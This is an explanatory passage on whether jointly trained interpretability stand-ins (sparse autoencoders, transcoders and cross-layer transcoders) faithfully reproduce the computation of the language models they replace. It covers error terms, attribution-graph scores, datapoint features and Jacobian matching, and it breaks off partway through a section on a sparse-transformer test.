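# Does joint training make interpretability models faithful to the network they explain?

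## What is trained, what it replaces and what faithful means

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how neural networks produce their behaviour by studying what goes on inside them. The raw parts of a network are hard to read, so researchers often train simpler parts to replace them. They then put these parts into the network and study the resulting hybrid, called a replacement model.

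A replacement model can give the same answer as the original language model but reach it differently. For example, both may answer "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, but the original may get to "Texas" first and then to its capital, while the replacement has a single part that links Dallas directly with Austin. Comparing only the answers would miss this difference. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists the fidelity of such replacements among the field's open problems. The problem gets harder when researchers train several replacements together, because training then determines how they divide the computation, with no guarantee that the network divides it the same way.

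### The network and its stand-ins

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predict the next token from the ones before it. Most of them are transformers. In a transformer each token has a vector of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer reads this vector and adds something to it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write a layer as two additions, which in slightly simplified notation are:

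$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \sum_h \text{attn}_h(x_{\text{pre}}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

The attention heads (the terms under the sum) bring in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one token at a time, passing its vector through neurons that each apply a simple nonlinear function. Because layers only add to this vector, what an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. If a stand-in for an early layer is slightly wrong, its error also reaches the later layers.

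Neurons make poor units of explanation because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap, so that most concepts are spread over several neurons. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) starts from this hypothesis. The stand-ins are meant to undo the overlap. Each has many learned units, called features, and a penalty or a fixed limit during training keeps all but a few of them at zero for any given token, in the hope that each feature will correspond to one concept.

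The simplest such model is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Its input is the activation vector $a$ at one place in the network, and its target is that same vector. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, write it as

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e a + b_e), \qquad \hat{a} = D^{\top} f + b_d$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, $f$ lists how active each feature is, and $D$ holds the direction that each feature writes. In their experiments on the small language model GPT-2 small, the activation vector had 768 entries and the SAE started out with 46,080 features. An SAE describes what a layer holds. It gives no account of how the network got it there.

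A transcoder has almost the same formula as an SAE, but it takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output, so it replaces part of the network's computation. This makes connections between features much easier to trace. Dunefsky and colleagues show that the direct contribution of an early transcoder feature to a later one, at the same token, is the early feature's activation times the dot product of the direction the early feature writes and the direction the later one reads. That dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every input. With SAEs on either side of an ordinary MLP, no fixed number plays this role, because the effect of one feature on another passes through all the MLP's neurons and changes with the input.

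In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) thinks that the field, himself included, underrated how big a step it was to move from SAEs to transcoders. If an SAE's features are readable and add up to the activation, they validly describe what the activation contains. But a transcoder models computation, and it can have readable features and a low error on its training data while computing the output differently from the MLP.

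SAEs and transcoders normally handle one layer at a time. A crosscoder uses a single set of features for several layers, or for several models. It reads the activations at all of those layers, sums their contributions to each feature, and reconstructs every layer's activations, with a separate output direction for each feature at each layer. Lindsey and colleagues wanted shared features partly because the same feature often persists through many layers, and separate SAEs would learn it again at each one.

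The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) applies the same idea to MLP computation. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, give the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ as

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the activations of the features that read at layer $\ell'$, and the matrix in front of it holds what those features write to layer $\ell$. The targets are the real MLP outputs.

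To turn a CLT into a replacement model, Ameisen and colleagues keep the original attention layers and replace every MLP output with $\hat{y}^{\ell}$. They train the CLT only on activations from the original network, never within the replacement model, where its inputs are already distorted by earlier reconstructions. With their largest CLT (10 million features), the replacement for an 18-layer language model gave the same top next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were a demanding test, because they included only cases where the original was right but less than 80% confident.

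### What "joint training" covers

Three different arrangements go by the name of joint training, and a method can use one of them without the others.

One form of joint training uses a loss at the network's output. Researchers insert a stand-in into the network, run the remaining layers, and adjust the stand-in until the final prediction resembles the original one. Braun and colleagues train SAEs this way and call the method end-to-end. The network's own weights stay frozen and there may be only one stand-in, but it still makes sense to call the training joint because its signal passes through all the later layers. The stand-in can therefore come to exploit whatever those layers do with its output.

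Crosscoders and CLTs share features across layers, but they normally train on the activations at each layer, with no reference to the final prediction. Their layers are tied together because one feature's activity affects the error at several layers. Adding up the losses of separate per-layer transcoders would not tie them together in this way. Each would learn much what it would have learned alone, since no weight appears in more than one layer's loss. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) ties the layers of a CLT more tightly by choosing the $K$ most active features for a token from all layers at once, so that the layers share a single budget. On the language model Qwen3-8B-Base, this budget ended up concentrated on the intermediate layers that are hardest to reconstruct.

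Finally, when several stand-ins sit in the network together during training, each may read either the original activations (the clean-input setting) or a residual stream that already contains the errors of earlier stand-ins (the error-propagating setting). *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) trained transcoders in both settings on a four-layer language model, with the loss at the output each time. In the error-propagating setting, a late stand-in can learn to correct the errors of earlier ones. The original layer does no such compensation, because it never receives those errors. An exact copy of each MLP would do about equally well in both settings.

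| Method | What the stand-in reads in training | Target | What makes it joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | Activation at one layer | The same activation | Not joint |
| Per-layer transcoder (Dunefsky and colleagues) | Input of one MLP | Output of that MLP | Not joint |
| End-to-end SAE (Braun and colleagues) | Activation at one layer | The network's final prediction | Output loss |
| Crosscoder (Lindsey and colleagues) | Activations at several layers | The same activations | Shared features |
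| CLT (Ameisen and colleagues) | Original residual stream | MLP outputs at the feature's layer and later | Shared features |
| Clean-input per-layer transcoders (Bushnaq and colleagues) | Original residual stream | The network's final prediction | Output loss |
| Error-propagating per-layer transcoders (Bushnaq and colleagues) | Residual stream with earlier errors | The network's final prediction | Output loss; stand-ins read each other |
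| Error-propagating CLT (Bushnaq and colleagues) | Residual stream with earlier errors | The network's final prediction | All three |

Evidence against one of these arrangements therefore doesn't necessarily count against the others. For example, the CLTs of Ameisen and colleagues cannot have learned to correct errors in their inputs, because their training inputs contained none, but they could still go wrong through shared features.

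### Same outputs, same activations, same mechanism

The 50% figure above measures agreement on outputs. A replacement can also match the network's activations at each layer. Ameisen and colleagues report a normalized error in these activations of about 11.5% for the same CLT, and 21.7% for a CLT with 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. Agreement in mechanism means that the replacement reaches its results by the same internal steps as the network. Ameisen and colleagues measure this by making the same change inside both models and comparing their responses. A closer match means higher "mechanistic faithfulness".

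One kind of agreement with the network does not guarantee the others. Braun and colleagues found that their end-to-end SAEs matched the network's output well but its later activations badly, so they also tried a version with an extra loss on those activations. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. Without one training term, the "bridging loss", the error in the activations stayed very low, but the output predictions drifted further from the original's when transcoder layers replaced the network's own. A small error in the activations can change the output a lot if it lies in a direction that later layers are sensitive to.

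For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues can add every reconstruction error back into the replacement model as a constant, which makes all its activations and outputs equal the original's by construction. They point out that even with this perfect match, the two models may use different mechanisms.

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested whether an open language model can be used to explain a closed one, without training a stand-in. They gave eleven models yes-or-no reading questions, then removed one sentence of the prompt at a time to find out which sentences each answer depended on. For the median pair of models, one model's preference between yes and no accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's, while the effect of removing a sentence on one model accounted for 45% of the variation in its effect on the other. Part of this gap arose because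 most models answer correctly, and among questions that both models got right, the gap could reverse. These networks were trained separately, so the results are weak evidence about CLTs, but they are a reason to be cautious about inferring too much from matching answers.

Olah compares the situation with sorting algorithms, where you can't tell from the sorted list alone which algorithm ran. Selection sort swaps the smallest remaining number to the front, while insertion sort moves each number in turn into its place among those before it. Both turn 3, 2, 1 into 1, 2, 3, but after one step selection sort has 1, 2, 3 in memory and insertion sort has 2, 3, 1. Olah argues that if two sorting algorithms have to match in memory after every step, they are probably the same algorithm. He thinks transcoders get some protection against computing the output differently from the network when each one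 has to predict the network's true activations. A transcoder has only one nonlinear step to get from the real input to the real output, which leaves little room to differ.

Matching intermediate states still leaves some room for a different algorithm. On the list 3, 1, 2, the two sorts pass through identical states (1, 3, 2 and then 1, 2, 3), so a test using only such lists could not distinguish them. Joint training can also weaken the comparison of intermediate states. A loss on the output alone removes it. A CLT keeps it, but its early features can write directly to later layers, so a late layer's values may be correct even if the features there did nothing. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates a shortcut of this kind in a small Boolean network.

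### Why the mechanism matters

The original network already predicts the next word on ordinary text. People build replacements to learn things that are hard to find out by running the network, such as how it will behave on unusual inputs or how changing one of its parts would affect it. A good fit on the training data is weak evidence that a replacement will match the network on unusual inputs. Ameisen and colleagues concede that a CLT with zero error on its training data might have learned a different function from the network's, and might then fail badly on other data. They hope that broad training data and the layer-by-layer targets make this less likely.

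In an online discussion of CLTs, Lange argued that faithfulness is a stronger claim than making the right predictions on new data. Two programs can multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method children learn in school, so their answers never differ. The difference in method may not matter to someone who only wants to predict the answers.

Which algorithm a program uses matters once someone intervenes on its intermediate values. Suppose one program computes 23 × 14 by repeated addition and another uses the school method. Adding 1 to the running total in the first program raises the answer by 1. The second program multiplies 23 by the 4 and by the 1 of 14, shifts the second result one place to the left, and adds the two. Adding 1 to that second result before the shift raises the answer by 10. A person with the wrong algorithm in mind would predict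 the wrong effect, even if they had predicted every product correctly until then.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes a test of this kind on the Dallas question. Anthropic researchers had used a CLT to draw an attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a diagram of how the active features contribute to each other and to the answer. The graph showed a "Texas" feature becoming active on the way to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed this feature in the original network and put in one for California, the network answered "Sacramento". A direct link from Dallas to Austin would not have produced that result.

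Šekrst and Geld nonetheless argue that such an explanation is primarily about the replacement. They write that a CLT counts as faithful if its outputs match the original network's, which overstates the case because CLT training also compares activations at every layer. But they are right that the Dallas test is only partly independent of the replacement, because the researchers switched the transcoder's features off and on, even though the answer "Sacramento" came from the original network.

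## How spliced-in loss and error terms measure what is left out

Experiments like the one with the "Texas" feature take a lot of work, and each tests a few steps on one prompt, so researchers usually start with easier tests. They put the stand-in into the network, run the hybrid on ordinary text and measure how much worse its predictions are. They can also examine the error term, the difference between the real activation and what the stand-in produced. Both measures show how much a stand-in leaves out, but a stand-in can sometimes improve its scores by computing the rest differently from the network.

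### Scoring a splice

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its cross-entropy loss on a token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that really came next. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, measure how much this loss rises, on average, when an SAE's reconstruction takes the place of the real activation. They also use the KL divergence, which compares the whole list of probabilities before the splice ($p_i$) with the list after it ($q_i$):

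$$\Delta\text{CE} = \text{CE}_{\text{spliced}} - \text{CE}_{\text{original}}, \qquad \text{KL} = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Suppose a network gives "Austin" a probability of 0.6, "Dallas" 0.3 and "Houston" 0.1, and that "Austin" is correct. With one stand-in, the probabilities become 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The loss rises from 0.51 to 0.92, and the KL divergence is 0.09. With a different stand-in, they become 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The loss stays at 0.51, but the KL divergence is 0.22. Someone who checked only the loss would conclude that the second stand-in was perfect, although by KL divergence it changed the network's predictions more than the first did.

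It's hard to tell from a raw loss figure whether a stand-in is good, so many papers turn it into a percentage called "loss recovered". The usual baseline is zero ablation, which means setting the activation to zero:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{\text{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \text{CE}_{\text{spliced}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \text{CE}_{\text{original}}}$$

Zero ablation of the residual stream wipes out everything the earlier layers wrote there, so even a poor stand-in can score well against it. Suppose the original loss is 3.0 and zero ablation raises it to 11.0, about as bad as guessing at random among 60,000 tokens. A stand-in that gives a loss of 3.4 then recovers 95% of the difference, even though the hybrid typically gives the correct token a third less probability than the network did. One with a loss of 5.0 typically cuts that probability by a factor of seven and still recovers 75%.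 If the baseline were the less destructive average activation, with a loss of 6.0, the same two stand-ins would recover 87% and 33%.

In 2024, Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on one layer of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and it recovered 98.2% of the loss against zero ablation. They estimated that training a language model with the same loss as the hybrid would take 10% of the compute used for GPT-4. Splicing in the SAE at a single layer had therefore undone most of the benefit of the training compute, even though 98.2% recovery made it look as if almost nothing was missing. The compute figure is more informative, but it is still derived from the loss. A hybrid with the same overall loss as a smaller model may make different mistakes.

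Reconstruction error takes even less compute to measure, because it requires no splice. Within one family of SAEs it can be a decent guide to the rise in loss. Gao and colleagues found a clean power law between the two when they varied only the size of the SAE, but the relation broke down in some cases when they changed the number of active features after training. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a research log, describes a worse mismatch across networks of different sizes. In the middle layers of larger networks, the SAEs explained more of the variance in the activations, but the spliced networks predicted text less well. The log attributes this to activations varying more in larger networks, which makes an error of a given size a smaller fraction of the total variance.

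### Replacing every layer at once

Stand-ins that each do little harm alone may do a lot of harm together. For example, the largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer model had a normalized error of about 11.5%, with an average of 88 features active per token (its L0), but the replacement model matched the original's top token only half the time. The 11.5% is the CLT's error when it reads real activations, while in the replacement model errors can compound from layer to layer. A mistake at any layer can also be enough to change the top token. The match rate improved as the CLTs grew, and it was higher than for per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features.

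The 50% also depends heavily on the prompts, which left out tokens that were easy for the original network. A replacement that always agrees with the network on easy tokens and half the time on hard ones would score 50% on a test like this, but 95% on a text where one token in ten is hard.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, report much higher agreement for per-layer transcoders on four Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The top token matched on 97.3% to 98.7% of prompts, and the KL divergence stayed below 0.003. The prompts come from a system that stores facts about a user, and each stops partway through a structured answer. In one of the three tasks, the next word has to be ADD, UPDATE, DELETE or NONE, which leaves little room for disagreement.

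Even so, a KL divergence that small would be remarkable for a network that has lost all of its MLPs. Mao and colleagues do not say whether they left out the error terms in this test. If they kept them, near-perfect agreement was guaranteed, and the figures do not measure how good the transcoders are.

### Exact agreement on one prompt

The guarantee comes from the way researchers build a "local replacement model", the version of a replacement that underlies attribution graphs. For a CLT the procedure of Ameisen and colleagues goes roughly as follows:

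1. Run the original network on one prompt and record its activations, its attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) and the denominators that its normalization steps divide by.
2. Replace every MLP with the CLT's features, which give a predicted output $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ at each layer $\ell$.
3. Hold the attention patterns and the denominators at their recorded values. This doesn't change the result on this prompt, but it makes everything between one feature and the next linear, so that contributions simply add up.
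4. Compute the error $\varepsilon^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}$ at each layer and token, where $y^{\ell}$ is the real MLP output, and add it back as a constant.

The outputs then agree exactly. The first layer receives the same input as in the original network, so its features take their recorded values, and prediction plus error equals the real output. The second layer therefore also receives the right input, and so on up to the last.

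This argument doesn't require the CLT to be any good. If all its features were stuck at zero, the error constants would equal the MLP outputs, and the match would still be exact. The match would also be exact for a CLT with random weights, or for one that had learned a different algorithm from the network's. A good replacement differs from a useless one only in how the output divides between features and errors, and in what happens when someone changes the activations.

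The local model also matches the network only on the prompt it was built for. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which builds such models from per-layer transcoders, notes that the error terms are specific to one input. Suppose an MLP outputs 5 on the first prompt and its transcoder predicts 4, so the error term is a constant 1. If the MLP outputs 7 on another prompt and the transcoder predicts 7.5, adding that 1 gives 8.5, which is further from 7 than the uncorrected prediction. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

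Step 3 also leaves out why the network attends to particular tokens, and no error term measures this omission. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph can show only what information moved between tokens. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in which year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced the answer "B" mainly to a feature that is active on the correct option, but it didn't show how the network determined that 1945 was correct, and it wouldn't have done so even if the CLT had zero error.

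### Error nodes and graph scores

In an attribution graph, each error constant becomes its own node. An error node can feed into features and the output, but it has no inputs because the method does not explain where the error came from. An explanation that traces influence back to an error node therefore can't go any further.

Error nodes sometimes dominate where an explanation would be most useful. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku for a program that searches for passwords, scrambling the letters of the request to disguise it, and the model refuses. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph doesn't show what in the request led to the refusal. The CLT had probably learned little about text like this.

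Ameisen and colleagues summarize the role of errors with two scores. They first take the absolute size of every contribution in the graph and rescale the inputs of each node so that they sum to 1. The influence of one node on another is then the total strength of all paths between them. With $A$ as the matrix of rescaled contributions, this is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $A$ covers paths of one step, $A^2$ paths of two steps, and so on.

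*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines both scores. Completeness is the fraction of the nodes' inputs that come from features or the prompt's tokens rather than errors, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more. The replacement score is the fraction of the influence on the output that runs from the prompt's tokens through features without passing through any error node.

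For one example prompt about telephone interviews with patent examiners, the graph from the 10-million-feature CLT had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. The graph from per-layer transcoders with the same number of features scored 0.78 and 0.37. Each pair of scores describes a single graph. Ameisen and colleagues plot the averages over their test prompts separately, and report that moving from per-layer transcoders to CLTs improved the scores more than any other change in method.

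The two replacement scores can be far apart even when completeness is almost the same, because the replacement score also depends on the number of steps in a path. If errors supply 20% of the input to every node, completeness is 0.80 whatever the graph looks like. The replacement score shrinks with each step, because 20% of the influence drops out each time, leaving 0.64 after two steps and 0.41 after four. Likewise, a completeness of 0.78 over four steps gives a replacement score of 0.37, the same as in the per-layer graph. CLT graphs usually have shorter paths, so much of the CLT's advantage here could come from taking fewer steps, without each step being any better explained. That is a real improvement if the network takes equally few steps, but if the CLT has skipped some of the network's steps, the skipping itself has raised the score.

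*CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents an open software library for training CLTs, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and for Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta. These scores are higher than those of the Anthropic example, although the CLTs explain only 70% to 80% of the variance in the MLP outputs. Evidently, a large error in the activations can account for only a small share of the influence in the graph, at least on some prompts.

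Comparisons between papers are risky for other reasons too. In a test on 300 conversations in *Turn-Averaged SAEs*, both scores rose with conversation length. Pruning, which removes minor nodes to make a graph readable, lowers the scores because Ameisen and colleagues count whatever they remove as error. On a prompt about the acronym of an invented security group, completeness was 0.87 for a graph with 236 nodes and 0.70 for one with 55. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses the versions of the scores from Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such graphs, and counts only features that belong to one of its labeled groups.

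Error nodes can also account for much more of the input to some kinds of features than to others. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) built local replacement models for FLUX.1, an image generator that processes text and image in separate streams. In the pruned graphs, earlier features accounted for 46% of the input to image-stream features, and errors, including those from cutting the graph short, accounted for 30%. For text-stream features, earlier features accounted for 84%.

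### What the errors contain

Early evidence suggested that SAE errors are not random noise, so it may not be reasonable to ignore them even when they are small. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) examined a puzzling result that Wes Gurnee had published earlier that year. Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with SAE reconstructions and, for comparison, with random points at the same distance from the original activations. The reconstructions changed the network's predictions much more. Gurnee called the SAE errors pathological because they seemed to do more harm than their size could explain.

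Lee and Heimersheim confirmed the result but objected to the comparison. Real activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, while a random step goes in all directions equally, including many that seem to matter little to later layers. They made a fairer baseline from the difference between two activations, either real ones or random ones with the same pattern of variation. Most of the gap disappeared with this baseline. The SAE errors were about as harmful as the baseline at layer 6, although a difference remained at some other layers.

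So SAE errors no longer look uniquely harmful, but they still disturb the network about as much as a real difference of the same size between activations. Lee and Heimersheim found a different pattern for SAEs trained using the network's final output. These SAEs made large errors that had little effect on the predictions until the researchers stretched them beyond a certain length. Training this way apparently produces errors to which the rest of the network is less sensitive, so the size of an error is much less useful for predicting its effect.

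Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) asked in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* whether SAE errors are predictable. Using SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, they fitted a linear map from each activation to the SAE's error on it. The map predicted about half of the error vector, though the figure ranged from 15% to 72% between SAEs. The size of the error was easier to predict, with 70% to 95% of its variance explained in most cases. Large SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens as small ones.

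This let Engels and colleagues split each error into a linear part, which the map predicts, and a nonlinear remainder. They think the linear part contains many features that the SAE hasn't learned yet, which would explain why that part shrinks as SAEs get bigger. In the middle layers, the nonlinear part stayed about constant as the SAEs grew with the number of active features held fixed. They also trained new SAEs on each part. The SAE for the nonlinear part reconstructed its target less well, and its features were harder to read. Both parts raised the network's loss in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear part isn't harmless noise. Bigger dictionaries alone may therefore not get rid of the error.

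*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when the errors are removed. It put SAEs on the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and treated both their features and their errors as nodes in the network. The errors made up between 1% and 15% of the variance. The task was to choose the right verb form after phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like". Fewer than 100 nodes, including errors, explained most of the network's performance. Removing the residual-stream error nodes severely damaged performance, while removing those of the MLPs and attention layers did less harm. This makes sense because a residual-stream SAE has to reproduce everything the network has added to the stream so far, while an MLP's SAE reproduces only what that MLP adds.

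*What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, a follow-up, found the same pattern in a larger model, Gemma-2 2B. It also found a problem with the measure that Marks and colleagues call faithfulness, the proportion of the network's performance that a circuit preserves. Like loss recovered, this ratio uses an ablated network as its baseline, and it can become extremely large when the full network is barely better than that baseline. For one circuit, the average was 0.833 on all prompts but 0.526 on the one-third of prompts where the network was confident. The circuit worked well on about half of those prompts and failed almost completely on the others.

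The follow-up also swapped in error terms from a sentence that needed the other verb form, and this pushed the network toward that form. So the errors seem to carry information about the particular sentence. One idea in the post is that they hold intermediate steps of a computation spread over several layers, which an SAE at a single layer can't recognize as features. The results are preliminary, and removing errors might also do damage by giving later layers unfamiliar inputs. But consistent with the idea, Engels and colleagues reduced the nonlinear error by using the outputs of SAEs at earlier layers, and this helped more than a better choice of active features did. This is an argument for training stand-ins together, since information from other layers can recover some of what a single-layer model misses.

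### When features absorb the error

The catch is that an error can also disappear because features have learned to cover for each other. This is possible even inside one SAE. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) considers a simple case in which every activation lies along a single direction $v$, and proves that infinitely many different SAEs reconstruct it with zero error. Take two features that write

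$$d_1 = 0.5\,v + 0.87\,u, \qquad d_2 = 0.5\,v - 0.87\,u$$

where $u$ is a direction perpendicular to $v$ that the network isn't using at all. If both features are always equally active, the $u$ parts cancel and the sum is exactly right. If someone removes one of them, the error jumps from zero to the full length of the original activation. In an attribution graph both features would count as explained input, since the scores ignore signs.

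With several stand-ins, the same thing can happen between layers. Suppose a network's first MLP adds 5 to some quantity and its second adds 3, for a total of 8. The first stand-in adds only 4. If the second stand-in is accurate, the total is 7 and the spliced-in loss shows that something is missing. But if training rewards only the final result, and the second stand-in reads the first one's output, it can learn to compensate by adding 4. The total is then 8 again and the loss returns to normal. Comparing each stand-in with its own MLP would still reveal the problem, because both are off by 1.

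In a CLT even that comparison can fail. Say the features at the second layer account for only 2 of the 3 units that the second MLP adds. With per-layer transcoders, the graph would have an error node worth 1. A CLT can instead let a feature from the first layer write the missing unit directly into the second layer's output. Every layer's output is then correct, the error node disappears, and both graph scores go up. The new feature may also be easy to read. But if the original network computes that unit at the second layer, from something the first layer computed, the graph with the error node is more faithful, because it marks the step as unexplained instead of explaining it wrongly.

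## Unfaithfulness in transcoders trained one layer at a time

A transcoder can depart from the network even when it is trained on a single MLP. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders this way, one per layer, for language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Such a transcoder's inputs and targets both come from the original network, so any departure must come from its architecture, its training data or its sparsity penalty. All three are also present when researchers train several transcoders together, so joint training does not cause every failure there, though it is an obvious possible cause when a CLT feature covers up a missing step.

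### A feature for something the layer doesn't do

In his 2025 note on faithfulness, Olah gives a small example in which the right answer is known. The layer takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values:

$$y_i = |x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

The layer has two neurons for each entry, one for positive values and one for negative values, and no entry affects any other. In the training data, each entry is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns almost exactly the same neurons as the layer.

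Olah then repeats one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, so often that it makes up 5% of the data. The transcoder now learns an extra feature, which contributes

$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

to the output. Take $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$. The product $p \cdot x$ adds up the first three entries, which gives 3 when the input is $p$, so the feature's activation is 1 and it writes exactly $p$. On nearly all other inputs the sum is below 2 and the feature stays off. Olah calls this a datapoint feature. The layer treats $p$ like any other input, so the feature describes something that happens only in the transcoder.

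This shortcut reduces the sparsity penalty. The input $p$ activates three features if the transcoder copies the layer's own neurons, but only one if it uses the datapoint feature. If the penalty is $s$ for each active feature and $p$ makes up a fraction $r$ of the data, the datapoint feature reduces the average penalty per input by $2rs$. Olah says a transcoder memorizes a point that the layer hasn't memorized only if the point is repeated in the training data and there is pressure toward sparse activations. When he varied the amount of repetition and the strength of this pressure, their product determined whether datapoint features appeared, which fits this calculation.

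In Olah's run, the shortcut for the repeated input $p$ also distorted the features that the transcoder uses for other inputs. With the shortcut active, the ordinary features for the first three entries must stay off at $p$, or the output would be twice what it should be. They had rotated to stay off, so they no longer read one entry each.

The same feature would be faithful if the layer had memorized $p$. This makes the problem hard to spot in language models, whose training text contains many repeated passages, such as software licenses. A feature active only on the opening of a common license is easy to interpret whether the network memorized the license or only the transcoder did. Olah can detect datapoint features in the toy model by measuring how much each feature writes along $p$, beyond what it writes to any single entry, but this requires knowing $p$ in advance. He describes the work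 as very preliminary and does not address how common such features are in practice.

### Matching the layer's derivatives

At $p$ itself, the transcoder's output is correct. The difference appears when the input changes a little. If the first entry rises from 1 to 1.1, the layer's first three outputs become 1.1, 1 and 1. The datapoint feature's activation rises to 1.1, so it writes 1.1 to all three. The Jacobian, a matrix that lists how fast each output changes with each input, captures this difference. For the first three entries at $p$, the two Jacobians are

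$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Olah argues that you can learn a lot about a single layer's mechanism from its Jacobian. In a ReLU layer, the Jacobian is the sum, over active neurons, of the outer product of each neuron's output and input weights. Reordering the neurons, or doubling a neuron's input weights while halving its output weights, changes the layer's weights but not its Jacobian.

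His proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, adds the squared difference $\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\|_F^2$ to the training loss, where the subscript $F$ means summing over all entries of the matrix. Computing this in full would be very expensive. An MLP in Gemma 3 4B, a fairly small open model from Google, has 2,560 inputs and 2,560 outputs, so its Jacobian has 6.6 million entries for every token. A random vector $v$ gives a cheap estimate, because if its entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1,

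$$\mathbb{E}_v \left\| J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{transcoder}}\,v \right\|^2 = \left\| J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}} \right\|_F^2$$

In the toy example the two matrices differ by 1 in six places, so the right-hand side is 6. If each entry of $v$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, all three signs agree a quarter of the time and the estimate is 12; otherwise it is 4. The average is 6, and computing the estimates doesn't require writing out either matrix.

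Training a network to match another's derivatives as well as its outputs predates transcoders. *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks* (Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) used this method to train one network to imitate another from fewer examples. Similarly, it takes two points to determine a straight line, but only one if the slope is also given. *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching* (2018) added derivative terms when transferring what one image network had learned to another of a different design. Czarnecki and colleagues also proved that for any finite set of inputs, and any choice of outputs and slopes at those inputs, some ReLU network matches them all. A transcoder could therefore match the MLP's values and derivatives on all its training data and still behave differently elsewhere.

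In Olah's toy model, Jacobian matching removed the datapoint feature, although the ordinary features for the three entries stayed slightly rotated. He warns that a transcoder could learn to exploit Jacobian matching with features that barely activate but have steep slopes. For example, $0.01 \cdot \text{ReLU}(100x - 99.99)$ adds only 0.0001 to the output at $x = 1$ but adds 1 to the slope. A sparsity penalty based on the size of the activations would barely penalize such a feature. Olah found that a penalty closer to counting the active features helped.

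He also thinks that a perfect match would be undesirable in a real network. If superposition spreads a concept over ten neurons, the Jacobian would have one strong component for that concept and nine weak ones for other things those neurons help represent, even when only the first concept is present. A transcoder trained to match all ten components would reproduce the nine weak ones, which are side effects of superposition.

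### Low error without the same neurons

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tested transcoders against known answers in a small language model trained on children's stories. They let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP be active at a time, so each MLP output is a sum of eight known vectors, the kind of structure transcoders are meant to find. They then trained a transcoder on the middle layer of the five. It also had 8,192 features, of which 8 could be active at a time, so it could have copied the MLP.

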